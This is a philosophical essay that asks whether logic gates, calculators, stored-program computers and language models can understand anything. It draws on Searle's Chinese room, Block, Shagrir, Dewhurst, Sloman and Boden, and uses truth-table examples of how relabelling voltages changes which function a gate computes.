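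A successful explanation of understanding would break it down into parts that understand nothing, so pointing out that a computer is just gates, and that gates understand nothing, doesn't show that the computer can't understand. Block's programme would be in trouble if the gates did understand. But their lack of understanding doesn't mean the programme will succeed, since a bag of unconnected gates understands nothing either.

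The cat in that AND gate has a mind, since it sees the mice and presumably wants to catch them. But we could replace the cat with an electromagnet and the computer would produce the same answers. The explanation requires only that no part needs understanding to do its job.

Block claims that this method explains intelligence, but he doesn't claim that it explains aboutness. The multiplier's states are about numbers, and so are the states of the adder inside it, so breaking the multiplier down into adders doesn't explain how anything comes to be about a number. He says that the computer model of the mind gets no account of aboutness "for free". He goes on to describe an account in which symbols get their meaning from their role in inference, perception and action, as when people say "two cats" on meeting a pair of cats. If understanding addition is just a competence, the half adder shows how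 part of it could be built from gates that have none of it. But if understanding also requires that the digits mean something to the adder, the gates and their wiring are at best half of the explanation.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, objected that dividing a task among simpler and simpler homunculi never gets rid of the homunculus. He imagined a computer that multiplies 6 by 8. At the top is a homunculus who can multiply, below him are some who can only add, below them are some who can only convert decimal to binary, and at the bottom is a crowd who just say "Zero one, zero one". Searle argued that nothing in the physics of a circuit makes a voltage a digit, so somebody outside has to treat it as a 0 or a 1. The user does this for an ordinary computer, but a brain has no user.

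Block agrees that the labels are partly conventional, and notes that swapping them turns an AND gate into an OR gate. But he answers that our choice is limited, because the device must still fit the whole truth table. We could also drop the labels, since the circuits in a lift stop it at the right floor whether or not anybody calls their voltages 0 and 1. Searle would reply that only the voltages, and not the computation, then explain what the lift does. He may be right, and that would count against the claim that the brain is a computer. But we could still explain an ability by dividing it among parts that work without understanding.

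Brains may not divide as neatly as adders do. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, recalled that in 1978 he had defended replacing the little man in the brain with a committee, and said he had since changed his mind about how to handle the temptation to put one there. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) argue that his later version implies, awkwardly, that the hierarchy researchers find by working down from people to neurons may not match the one they find by working up from neurons to people. The two match in a half adder because an engineer designed it that way. A working circuit therefore shows that an ability can arise from parts that lack it, but not that people's abilities arise in the same way.

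### A mill, a room and a stadium

Gottfried Leibniz gave an early version of the argument from parts in his *Monadology* (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*). He imagined a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged until we could walk into it as we would into a mill. Inside we would find "only parts which work one upon another" and nothing that could explain a perception. He concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, not to a machine.

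If we walked through an enlarged half adder, we would see switches opening and closing but no addition, even though the half adder does add. Adding is a relation between the inputs and outputs across all four cases, so we couldn't see it by looking at any one place in the machine. Similarly, not seeing understanding inside a machine doesn't show that it isn't there. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a visitor to an enlarged brain would see, at best, squirts of neurotransmitter.

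Leibniz also made a stronger claim, that the parts could never *explain* a perception. The corresponding claim about addition is false, as the table of four sums shows. Many people still think he was right about conscious experience. Whether he would be right about understanding depends on what understanding requires besides competence.

Searle imagined himself in a room, following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols to answer questions about stories in Chinese, a language he doesn't understand. He also answers questions about stories in English. To people outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good, but he understands only the English ones. He concluded that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks. The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes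 a ledger of rules, scratch paper and stores of Chinese symbols, and that the whole system understands. Block supports this by pointing out that even if Bill has never sold uranium to North Korea, his company may have.

Searle found it implausible that a man and some bits of paper could understand what the man alone does not. His main answer was that if the man memorised the whole system, he would still understand no Chinese, and neither would the system, because "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".

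This answer replaces one doubtful inference with another. The man is part of the system while he is in the room, but once he has memorised everything, the system is part of him, as Searle himself says. Searle therefore has to argue from "the man doesn't understand Chinese" to "nothing in the man understands Chinese", but a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as an edible apple is part of an inedible tree. The philosopher Jack Copeland, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, gives the example of parts of our brains that solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, though we may be unable to solve them ourselves. Bennett and Hacker would deny that any part of a brain solves equations, but the apple example alone shows that the inference is invalid.

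Block makes the same point by imagining that the man simulates the Chinese speaker as a nine-to-five job. If somebody speaks English to him during working hours, he follows the program and asks them, in Chinese, to speak Chinese. If the Chinese speaker decides to become a magician, work on that plan stops when the man goes home at five and resumes when he returns to his job. Block concludes that two systems share one body. The man is unaware of the Chinese system's thoughts, but that doesn't show that it has none, since in cases of multiple personality one personality is often unaware of the others.

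Searle had already considered a version of this view. He replied that the two systems are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. I think that is fair, and Block concedes something similar when he says that people will see a Chinese system there to the extent that they find the symbol-processing theory of mind plausible on other grounds. The systems reply shows that Searle hasn't proved that the system understands nothing, but it gives no reason to think that the system does understand.

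Other writers have replaced the man with a crowd, which is closer to a computer made of gates. In Anatoly Mickevich's story "The Game" (1961), 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours. Each does a little binary arithmetic on a number from one neighbour and passes the result to another. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The main character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

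The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland used a crowd to argue the other way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, they pointed out that each member does so little of the work that we shouldn't expect any of them to grasp the whole. Searle replied that the crowd obviously doesn't understand Chinese collectively either. The philosopher David Cole gives a good reason to doubt that this is obvious. He imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious and knows what it is doing. The neurons would wrongly find it just as implausible that together they understand English.

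### When does the step from parts to whole fail?

The argument from parts relies on the inference that if no part of a thing has a property, the whole doesn't have it either. This inference is safe for some properties. If no part of a necklace contains gold, the necklace contains no gold. But the inference fails when the whole can get the property from the number or arrangement of its parts. A water molecule is not wet, but a puddle is, because wetness depends on how vast numbers of molecules cling to one another and to a surface.

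The half adder is a better example because it consists of gates. The XOR gate's output, read as the answer, is right for three sums and wrong for 1 + 1. The AND gate's output is right only for 0 + 0. Neither gate can add two binary digits, but together they get all four sums right, so the inference is not valid for every property.

To make the argument valid, its defender must add the premise that a whole can understand only if at least one of its parts does. If a person's understanding comes only from neurons and other cells, none of which understands anything, this premise implies that nobody understands anything. Leibniz could accept the premise because he thought that perception belongs to something without parts, but Searle can't, because he holds that brains produce understanding by ordinary biological processes.

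A more cautious defender could say that neurons can add up to understanding but gates can't. This avoids the absurd result, but the defender must then explain the difference. Searle's answer, as set out in the Internet Encyclopedia, is that programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and formal operations alone are not enough for content, so no program is enough for a mind. This argument is valid, but it isn't an argument from parts, because it applies directly to a whole computer and doesn't rely on any claim about individual gates. Its most disputed premise is that formal operations are not enough for content. The usual support for this is the Chinese room, which again raises the systems reply.

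Someone who says that gates can make up a machine that understands Chinese also needs to explain how, not just point out that wholes sometimes have properties their parts lack. Chemists can explain how molecules that are not wet make up a wet puddle, and the table of four sums shows how gates that can't add make up an adder. The claim about understanding needs the same kind of explanation.

### Is a language model only a very long equation?

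The same inference comes up in disputes about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Each prediction takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which is done by the gates in ordinary computer chips. Anders Søgaard had argued that such machines can grasp meaning and therefore understand. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) replied in *Why machines do not understand* that there is nothing in a language model that the machine could be said to understand, since it works, "after all", by applying "a gigantically long equation".

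The words "after all" suggest that the second claim supports the first, but it doesn't without another premise. A half adder works by opening and closing switches, and it also adds. Block calls his general reply to such arguments the "Reductionist Cruncher". If a circuit-level description showed that the program-level description was defective, then a description in terms of quantum fields would show that the circuit-level one was defective, and so on down.

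Block illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A round peg one inch across won't go through a square hole with a one-inch diagonal, because each side of the hole is only 1/√2 inches, or about 0.71. We could describe every molecule in the peg and the board instead, but the geometric explanation would still be correct, and it would also cover pegs and boards made of other materials. In the same way, the fact that a model applies a long equation doesn't rule out that it understands something. Block's reply doesn't show that the model does understand, though. He says that describing a thing in certain terms doesn't prove that those terms explain anything, and that we have to find this out case by case.

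Landgrebe and Smith also offer other premises. They argue that people's sentences get their meaning from what the speakers intend, and that writing preserves only traces of those intentions, in the relations between the words. A model trained on text captures only those traces. They also hold that a machine will never have a will or consciousness, because nobody can model either of them mathematically. If these premises are true, they are enough to support the conclusion, regardless of how long the equation is or whether there is one.

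Their best point against Søgaard is a counterexample like the XOR gate. Automatic theorem provers, programs that derive logical formulas from axioms, can be said to have a semantics in the logician's sense, but nobody claims that they understand the formulas. So having a semantics of some kind isn't enough for understanding. Their claim that inference is "an exclusively human capability" looks much weaker. In 2025, language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where competitors have to write proofs. Anyone who denies that this was inference must use "inference" to mean more than getting from premises to a conclusion that follows from them.

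In the survey *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) reply to critics who make a related argument, that a program trained only to predict the next token can't be doing anything as complex as thinking. They call it a misconception that a simple training objective implies simple processing. They compare training with evolution, where the objectives are roughly to survive and reproduce, but which has led animals to defend territory and form social bonds.

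The comparison shows that the critics' inference is invalid, but it does not show what happens inside any particular model. For that, the survey cites circuit tracing. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many of a model's artificial neurons, where each pattern corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as Texas. They then trace how these patterns affect one another and the output. When they asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found that it first got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The method takes a lot of manual labelling and works only for some prompts.

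This is good evidence that we can say more about a model than that it does arithmetic. Researchers found a division of labour of the kind Block describes in a system that nobody had designed to have it. The result is much weaker evidence of understanding. A pair of lookup tables, one listing the state for each city and the other the capital of each state, could produce the same two steps, and few people would say that the tables understand geography. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that it is premature to dismiss the possibility that language models understand, and the Dallas result supports that limited conclusion.

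## If a gate understood something, what would it be?

If an XOR gate understood something, the obvious candidate would be XOR itself, the function in its truth table. But the gate has only voltages, and engineers decide which voltage stands for 1 and which for 0 in the table. If they had chosen the other way round, the same gate would have computed a different function.

### Swapping the labels

This is what happens to an XOR gate if we call the high voltage 0 instead of 1 on every wire:

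| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | low | 1, 1 → 0 | 0, 0 → 1 |

The third column is XOR and the fourth is XNOR, which outputs 1 when the inputs are the same. The same swap turns an AND gate into an OR gate:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
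|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

A half adder consists of these two gates, and Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, notes that after the swap it consists of an OR gate and an XNOR gate. It then no longer adds correctly:

| Input voltages | Output voltages (left, right) | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
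|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low, low | 0 and 0 give 00, or 0 | 1 and 1 give 11, or 3 |
| low, high | low, high | 0 and 1 give 01, or 1 | 1 and 0 give 10, or 2 |
| high, low | low, high | 1 and 0 give 01, or 1 | 0 and 1 give 10, or 2 |
| high, high | high, low | 1 and 1 give 10, or 2 | 0 and 0 give 01, or 1 |

The circuit computes a + b under the usual labels and a + b + 1 under the new ones. Swapping the labels replaces each input digit d with 1 − d and each two-digit answer s with 3 − s. So when the new inputs are a and b, the hardware adds 1 − a and 1 − b to get 2 − a − b, which we read as 3 − (2 − a − b) = a + b + 1.

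We can also keep 0 and 1 as they are and change which output stands for which digit. *Pondering computation in the real world* describes a home-made half adder that shows its answer with a red and a green light. If we switch the labels on the lights, the same circuit gives 2 for 0 + 1 and 1 for 1 + 1.

The same gate can be read as computing XOR or XNOR, depending on how an engineer labels its voltages, which is a problem for the claim that it understands XOR. A person who understands XOR presumably understands XNOR too, since knowing what it is for two things to differ requires knowing what it is for them to be the same. But she can tell the two apart. A child shown two cards changes her answer when you ask whether they are the same instead of whether they differ. The gate has one response to each pair of voltages, and any evidence that it understands XOR is equally good evidence that it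 understands XNOR instead. Only the engineer's label favours one over the other, so the content seems to come from the engineer.

One could reply that the high output means that the input voltages differ, however we label them. Some philosophers think that a state means whatever it reliably correlates with, a view Block illustrates with tree rings, which correlate with the tree's age. But on this view the high output's meaning is only about voltages, so it doesn't settle whether the half adder adds its inputs or gives an answer one higher than their sum.

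It also makes mistakes hard to explain. A gate with one input stuck at the low voltage copies the other input, so we could say it now reports that input correctly. To say that it gets XOR wrong, we need some reason to think it was supposed to compute XOR.

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf conclude in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* that a system's physical behaviour doesn't determine which function it computes, except in special cases. One exception is the majority function, which outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. If we swap the labels, it is still the majority function. Another is a full adder, which adds two digits and a carried digit. By the same algebra as before, its relabelled answer is 3 − (3 − a − b − c) = a + b + c. The half adder gets an extra 1 because it behaves like a full adder whose third input is always low, and if low means 1, that input adds 1 to every answer.

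Even so, the full adder's voltages don't determine which sum it is doing. If its inputs are high, low and low, it is computing either 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 or 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. We can therefore know for certain that a circuit adds even when there is no fact about which numbers it has just added.

### A gate with three voltages

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini isn't troubled by relabelling, because it changes neither how a system works nor what it can do. He calls it "a purely observer-dependent maneuver" in a passage quoted in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024). He thinks the harder problem is deciding which physical states to count as the same.

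Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, illustrates this problem with a device that responds to three ranges of voltage: low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To describe it with only two digits, we have to group medium with either low or high. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows cover every case:

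| Input voltages | Output voltage | If medium is 0 | If medium is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The device is an AND gate if medium counts as 0 and an OR gate if medium counts as 1. Low is 0 and high is 1 in both cases, so this differs from the earlier swap. Shagrir describes a second device whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. It is an XOR gate if medium counts as 0 and an OR gate if medium counts as 1. Side by side, the two devices are therefore a half adder if medium counts as 0 and a pair of OR gates if it counts as 1.

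Shagrir grants that building circuits this way might be costly and ineffective, but he uses them to argue that what a system computes depends partly on what its states mean. Suppose the first device is part of a fruit sorter. If a low output means apples, and medium and high outputs both mean oranges, it is working as an OR gate. If low and medium both mean apples, and high means oranges, it is working as an AND gate. Swapping apples and oranges wouldn't change how the voltages are grouped, because the grouping depends only on which voltages share a meaning. The meanings therefore settle the grouping, but they don't alone settle which group is 1.

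If Shagrir is right, we can't explain what a gate's states mean by saying that it computes XOR, because we would already need to know something about their meaning to say so. He accepts that anyone who hopes to explain the mind by computation must also explain meaning, not assume it.

### Does anything compute without an observer?

Searle argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", so a voltage is a 0 or a 1 only if somebody treats it as one. This goes further than his Chinese room argument, where he took for granted that computers manipulate symbols.

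He gave two reasons. The first is that we can describe anything in terms of 0s and 1s. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. The second, which he thought was deeper, is that whether something computes depends on how people use or regard it, as with a chair. We might find chair-shaped objects in nature that we could sit on, but nothing functions as a chair until somebody uses it or regards it as one. He contrasted this with the heart, which pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it.

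Block answers that the wall fails his requirement that a device fit the whole truth table. We might read two of the wall's states as 0 and 1 and a later state as their sum, but nothing about the wall guarantees the right answer for other inputs. Dewhurst adds that the wall contains nothing like strings of digits or parts that process them, so calling it a computer explains nothing.

Searle agreed that a stricter definition of computation, requiring the right causal relations between states, could probably exclude the wall. He denied that this would help, because somebody would still have to interpret the states that passed the test. Relabelling supports him. Block's condition excludes the wall, but it doesn't determine whether the gate computes XOR or XNOR, since the gate fits all four rows of either table, depending on how its states are labelled.

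But it doesn't support the claim that computation is entirely up to us, because the hardware limits which functions we can choose from. Even if we label each wire separately, so that high is 1 on one wire and 0 on another, an XOR gate can be read only as XOR or XNOR. An AND gate can be read as eight of the sixteen functions of two bits, but never as XOR.

One comment on *Pondering computation in the real world* argues that somebody has to decide what an adder's inputs represent, but once the adder exists, it turns the same inputs into the same outputs each time without anyone's mind being involved. I think this is right about how the adder works, but it doesn't settle what a gate would understand, because the gate produces only a pattern of voltages without us, and we choose whether to read that pattern as XOR.

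### Computing without content

Dewhurst accepts that voltages don't settle which logical function a gate performs ("By itself a voltage level does not mean anything"), but he denies that this makes it unclear what the gate computes. Suppose one gate outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. Another outputs 0 volts if both inputs are 0 volts, and 5 volts otherwise. With suitable labels, either could serve as an AND gate. But if we put them in the same machine and give each inputs of 0 and 5 volts, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 5, so we can distinguish them without mentioning logic or meaning. Dewhurst thinks this is enough to identify a computation, and that the logical function is a separate matter that depends on context.

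Dewhurst has to say that Shagrir's pair of devices and an ordinary half adder perform different computations, even though both can add, because the pair responds to three ranges of voltage and the half adder to two. No two physical devices are exactly alike, so on his view perhaps no two ever perform the same computation, which he calls a serious issue. He suggests that experts could decide which physical differences are relevant, much as experts on the heart decide which differences between two hearts matter.

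Shagrir objects that scientists routinely explain how a device adds by saying that it combines AND with XOR, and they would give the same explanation for a device with two voltage ranges as for one with three. Dewhurst would have to say that this isn't a computational explanation, which is hard to believe.

Even if Dewhurst can answer this, his view doesn't help someone who thinks the gate understands XOR. He argues that the gate computes something whether or not anybody interprets it, but he does so by leaving XOR out of the description of what it computes.

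### Can the surroundings settle it?

Piccinini suggests looking at what a circuit's inputs and outputs connect to. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* discusses a circuit with two sensors and a mechanical arm. We would call the circuit an OR gate if the arm moves when at least one sensor is stimulated, and an AND gate if it moves only when both are. Classifying the circuit this way requires no claim about what the voltages mean.

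Shagrir replies that the arm may have the same problem as the circuit. Suppose a high output moves the arm a long way, a medium output moves it a little, and a low output doesn't move it at all. If a small movement counts as moving, the circuit is an OR gate. Otherwise, it is an AND gate. We could look further away, at whether the arm reaches an apple, but perhaps a small movement reaches the small apples.

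Fresco and colleagues respond by asking what the behaviour is for. They imagine a kind of plankton with two light sensors. It swims upwards if both detect bright light, drifts if neither detects any light, and otherwise moves sideways. Shagrir's first device follows the same pattern. If the plankton is looking for food near the surface, swimming upwards is the result that counts, so its circuit computes AND. If it is getting away from rivals, any movement will do, so the circuit computes OR. They insist that this account relies on functions, not meanings, just as hearts and wings have functions without representing anything.

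They also accept that, strangely, two physically identical circuits can differ in what they compute. Suppose the circuit evolved to compute AND because another part of the plankton used the result. Half the population then moves to another continent, where that part still benefits the plankton but no longer uses the result. The circuit computes AND in the old home and nothing in the new one. If the plankton's understanding depended on what it computes, it could lose that understanding just by moving. Some philosophers would accept this. Block's swamp duplicate of a brain also lacks thoughts that the original has, purely because of its history.

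This approach gives us an answer to Searle, who accepts that pumping is a fact about hearts. If evolution can give a heart a function, it can presumably give one to the plankton's circuit, which would then be more like a heart than a chair. Searle could reply that evolution favoured the swimming and not the 0s and 1s. This reply has some merit, because the function settles only the grouping. Fresco and colleagues admit in a footnote that relabelling is still possible once the grouping is fixed. If the plankton's circuit is AND with bright light as 1, it is OR with bright light as 0. An XOR gate from a factory is like a chair in any case, since its function comes from the people who make and use it.

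### What makes one value true?

People often read 1 as "true" and 0 as "false". In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman asked what could make this reading correct for the machine itself. The manual may define 1 as "true", but the two values can play exactly symmetrical roles in a computer. The machine's operations fit equally well if we treat 1 as "false" and swap "and" with "or". The same is true of a bigger computer, because we can swap the labels throughout it.

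Sloman considered two remedies that fail. One is to have the machine store statements, but it could store false ones as easily as true ones. The other is to have it prove things, so that a completed proof signifies truth and a failed one falsity. But we can also describe any proof as a refutation that starts by assuming its conclusion is false.

Sloman then proposed three things that could distinguish true from false. The first is checking. If a machine tests its stored statements instead of assuming they are correct, truth is linked to passing the tests, but only loosely, because the tests may contain errors. The second is a convention of storing only true statements, so that being stored marks a statement as true. The third, which he thought went deeper, is a connection between the machine's beliefs and its own desires. True beliefs generally help it plan successfully for what it wants.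 This link is also loose, because a true belief combined with a false one can lead to a disastrous plan.

A bare gate keeps no record, since its output disappears when its inputs change. It therefore has nothing to check and no stored contents that could count as true. It also has no desires, so neither output is better for it than the other.

The storing convention makes the two values different, but something else has to make one of them mean "true". Similarly, a list of names on a host's kitchen table may show the guests who are coming or the guests who aren't. You can't tell which from the names, but you find out when the host lays a place for each of them.

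Checking does more, and an XOR gate can be part of the checker. Suppose a machine has one bit of memory to record whether a door is open, and a sensor that gives a high voltage when the door is open. An XOR gate compares the memory with the sensor. When they differ, the gate's output is high and the machine flips the memory, so the memory comto match the sensor. If we use an XNOR gate instead, the memory comes to be the opposite of the sensor, which is just as good a record if we read a low voltage in memory as "open". Checking therefore makes the record accurate but doesn't determine which voltage in memory means that the door is open.

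### What would fix the labels?

We can try to settle the half adder's labels by connecting it to something countable. For example, a sweet machine could have two coin slots, with a coin in either slot making that slot's input wire high. A high voltage on the right-hand output releases one sweet, and one on the left-hand output releases two, so you get one sweet for one coin and two for two coins. It then seems obvious that high means 1 and the machine is adding coins.

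The other reading is still possible, though. The machine can release at most three sweets, when both outputs are high, so we can count how many of those three it holds back. It holds back three with no coins and two empty slots, two with one coin and one empty slot, and one with two coins and no empty slots. The number held back is always the number of empty slots plus one, which is a + b + 1 again.

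Connecting the circuit to the world ties each set of labels to a subject, but doesn't determine which subject to use. We choose coins and sweets because customers pay to get sweets, and nobody pays to have them held back. By that standard, a machine that takes a coin and gives nothing has failed. So the smallest addition that determines the labels has three parts, none of which extra gates alone would supply: something in the world that affects the inputs, something that the output does, and a standard by which the result is a success or a failure.

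The sweet machine's standard comes from its owner and customers, so its voltages have only derived intentionality. Sloman's third suggestion would put the standard inside the system, as a desire of its own. The plankton falls in between. It may not want anything, but moving the wrong way can leave it hungry, however anyone interprets its circuit. That could give us a reason to read bright light as 1, if the circuit's function is to make the plankton swim up to feed. But it wouldn't show that the plankton understands AND, since Fresco and colleagues think its circuit could have this function without representing anything.

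## Do calculators and simple computers understand anything?

Nothing inside an XOR gate determines whether its high voltage means 1 or 0. Sloman found the same problem with "true" and "false" in a whole computer, but thought that a plain computer gives some of its other symbols a meaning of their own. The philosopher Margaret Boden argued something similar about programs, and the philosopher Larry Hauser concluded that his pocket calculator thinks. All three base their arguments on what calculators or computers do, and a gate does a few of those things too.

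### Symbols that make a machine act

Sloman starts with machines that he is sure understand nothing. A filing cabinet contains information but is inert. Copiers and card-sorters are active but don't understand anything either. He thinks an ordinary computer is different, even without any artificial intelligence program, because symbols inside it direct what it does. He gives a causal definition of reference for such a machine, in which a symbol refers to a thing if it makes the machine's activities "relate to or involve" that thing. A symbol denotes an action if it makes the machine perform that action.

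A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. Suppose the instruction 010 00101 makes it copy the contents of memory location 5 into a working register. The first three digits select the action, and the last five select the location (00101 is 5 in binary). If we change the last digit to 0, the machine copies from location 4 instead, without anyone having to read the instruction.

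This sort of meaning doesn't depend on which voltage we label 1. If we call the high voltage 0 instead of 1, we write the instruction as 101 11010 and have to list the location as 26 in the manual, but the same voltages still make the machine copy from the same spot on the chip.

Sloman's claim about numbers is weaker. He says that a symbol refers to a number for a machine if the machine handles it in the way characteristic of counting or adding, and he compares this with a young child, whose number words are a memorised sequence used for counting. When a four-digit binary counter goes from 0011 to 0100, we can read this as going from 3 to 4. If we swap the labels 0 and 1, the same change goes from 1100 to 1011, or from 12 to 11. If the machine has to run a loop 15 times, the first reading gives the passes made and the second gives the passes left. The machine is counting under both readings,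 but Sloman's definition doesn't determine whether the symbol refers to 3 or to 12.

The definition is also broad. Pressing a copier's start button makes it copy, so by this definition the press denotes copying to the copier. Sloman could answer that by a symbol he means a structure that can be stored, compared and searched for, and that the parts of an instruction, such as the action and the location, can vary independently. A button press has no such parts. It is harder to see how he would deal with mistakes. If a fault makes the address 00101 select location 4, an engineer will say that the machine is using the wrong location, judging by what the designer intended. By Sloman's definition, however, the address now refers to location 4, because that is the location it makes the machine use.

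One input of an XOR gate can act as a command of sorts. If the first input is 0, the output is the same as the second input, and if it is 1, the output is the opposite of the second. So we can read a 0 on the first wire as "pass it on" and a 1 as "flip it". Engineers use XOR gates this way in circuits that both add and subtract, where one control wire determines whether a row of gates flips the digits of a number. But the truth table is symmetrical, so the second input is just as much a command to pass on or flip the first. The gate treats its two inputs alike, whereas a computer treats instructions differently from data, so Sloman would presumably class the gate with the copier.

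### Which conditions does a gate meet?

Sloman's case rests on more than reference. He lists thirteen conditions typical of someone who uses a language with understanding, and comments on how far a machine could meet them. The table covers seven of these conditions. Its last column follows his comments on computers, and the other two show how the same conditions apply to a bare gate and to a calculator limited to basic arithmetic.

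| Condition | XOR gate | Calculator | Stored-program computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex symbols built from simple ones by rules | No | Yes, digits form numerals and numerals form sums | Yes |
| Symbols that refer to things or actions | Barely, since either input can act as a command | Yes, keys select operations | Yes, including its own memory locations |
| Symbols that refer to numbers | Only as part of an adder | Yes | Yes |
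| Symbols that express "if" | No | No | Yes, in conditional instructions |
| Telling true formulas from false ones | No | No | Yes, for its own internal states |
| Inference | No | Only from a sum to its answer | With a suitable program |
| Goals | No | No | Simple ones, with a suitable program |

The calculator's column covers only what a user can key in. Many calculators contain a small processor whose fixed program includes conditional instructions.

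When we say that an XOR gate outputs 1 if its inputs differ, the "if" is part of our description, not part of the gate. A computer's memory, however, can hold an instruction such as "if these two locations hold the same number, skip the next step", and a programmer can replace it with a different one. To carry out the instruction, the machine can use a row of XOR gates to compare the numbers digit by digit. For 0110 and 0100 the gates give 0010, and a 1 anywhere in the result means that the numbers differ. Sloman says that the result of such a test counts as a truth value partly because of its role in conditional instructions, where it determines what the machine does next. An XOR gate on its own produces an output but doesn't use it to select a further action.

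Having goals was the condition that computers were furthest from meeting when Sloman wrote in 1985. What people understand matters to them, and he thought information could matter to a machine only if the machine had its own desires and preferences. It would need "motive generators", parts that create and modify goals. If its goals then developed through years of experience, we could no longer say that they were only the programmer's. A machine without these could still understand well enough to be "an utterly slavish servant", but Sloman wouldn't trust it to look after children.

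Searle would say that every "yes" in the table describes voltages causing other voltages. Sloman expected his list to look question-begging. He replied that his case rests on how many fragments of understanding fit a machine, and he challenged critics to say precisely what is missing. The challenge is reasonable, but the length of the list is weaker evidence than he suggests. Several of the conditions depend on the same disputed step, from "this symbol makes the machine do something" to "this symbol means something to the machine", and if that step is mistaken, those conditions all fail.

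### One boundary or many?

Sloman thinks that "understanding" stands for a cluster of capacities, and he doesn't conclude that computers simply do understand. He thinks it is pointless to ask which of these capacities real understanding requires, because the everyday word isn't that precise. Even the seven conditions in the table could combine in up to 2⁷ = 128 ways (fewer in practice, since some depend on others), and people have never had a reason to decide which combinations the word covers.

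Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, expects many small discontinuities between things with minds and things without, because a working program can't contain half a conditional instruction. He thinks it is a mistake to look for one great divide, and another to conclude, on failing to find it, that there must be a smooth continuum. He gives the example of a brain-damaged person who has lost some of the capacities involved in interpreting language but not others. Arguing about whether that person still understands may be as silly as arguing about whether a circle is an ellipse, a classification that mathematicians find useful and wheel-makers don't. It is more useful to describe which capacities are missing, since a patient who knows what is happening around him but can't care about it is in a different position from one who cares but can't know.

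Sloman's view bears on the argument that adding one gate at a time can never turn a system that understands nothing into one that understands something. Suppose we build a computer gate by gate. At some point, one more gate completes the circuit that carries out conditional instructions, and the machine gains a new ability. Other gates complete other abilities. If Sloman is right, each of these is a real change, but nothing about the machine or the word "understand" makes any one of them the point where understanding begins. He can still agree that a single gate understands nothing, because he accepts that there are clear cases at both extremes, and a gate has almost none of the capacities in the cluster.

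Some capacity could still be necessary for understanding, even if there are unclear cases. It is unclear when a sapling becomes a tree, for example, but every tree is a plant. Searle could accept everything Sloman says about brain damage and still insist that nothing understands a language unless the words mean something to it.

### Boden's foothold in meaning

Boden (1988), in *Escaping from the Chinese Room*, rejected Searle's claim that theories which treat the mind as a computer are purely formal and so can't help to explain it. Searle had written, in *Can Computers Think*, that a computer's zeroes and ones are just numerals and "don't even stand for numbers". Boden answered that a program is more than a formal pattern because running it has effects. For example, an instruction to compare two symbols makes the machine compare them. She argued that these effects give the program a foothold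 in meaning. The foothold is modest, since it concerns what the machine does and not anything in the outside world.

Boden also reinterprets the Chinese room. The man in it understands no Chinese, but he must understand English to follow his rule book. She thinks a computer relates to its programming language roughly as the man relates to English. On her account, learning a language means setting up the right causal connections between words and the world, and between words and the procedures for interpreting them. A computer that responds correctly to its instructions already has some connections of the second kind.

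A critic can reply that the man knows what "compare" means and could refuse to do it, while the computer just runs. A player piano illustrates the worry. Each hole in its paper roll has a consequence for the piano, since the hole's position selects the note and its length sets how long the note lasts, but few people would say that the piano understands music. Boden can accept this because she claims only a foothold in meaning, which is much less than understanding.

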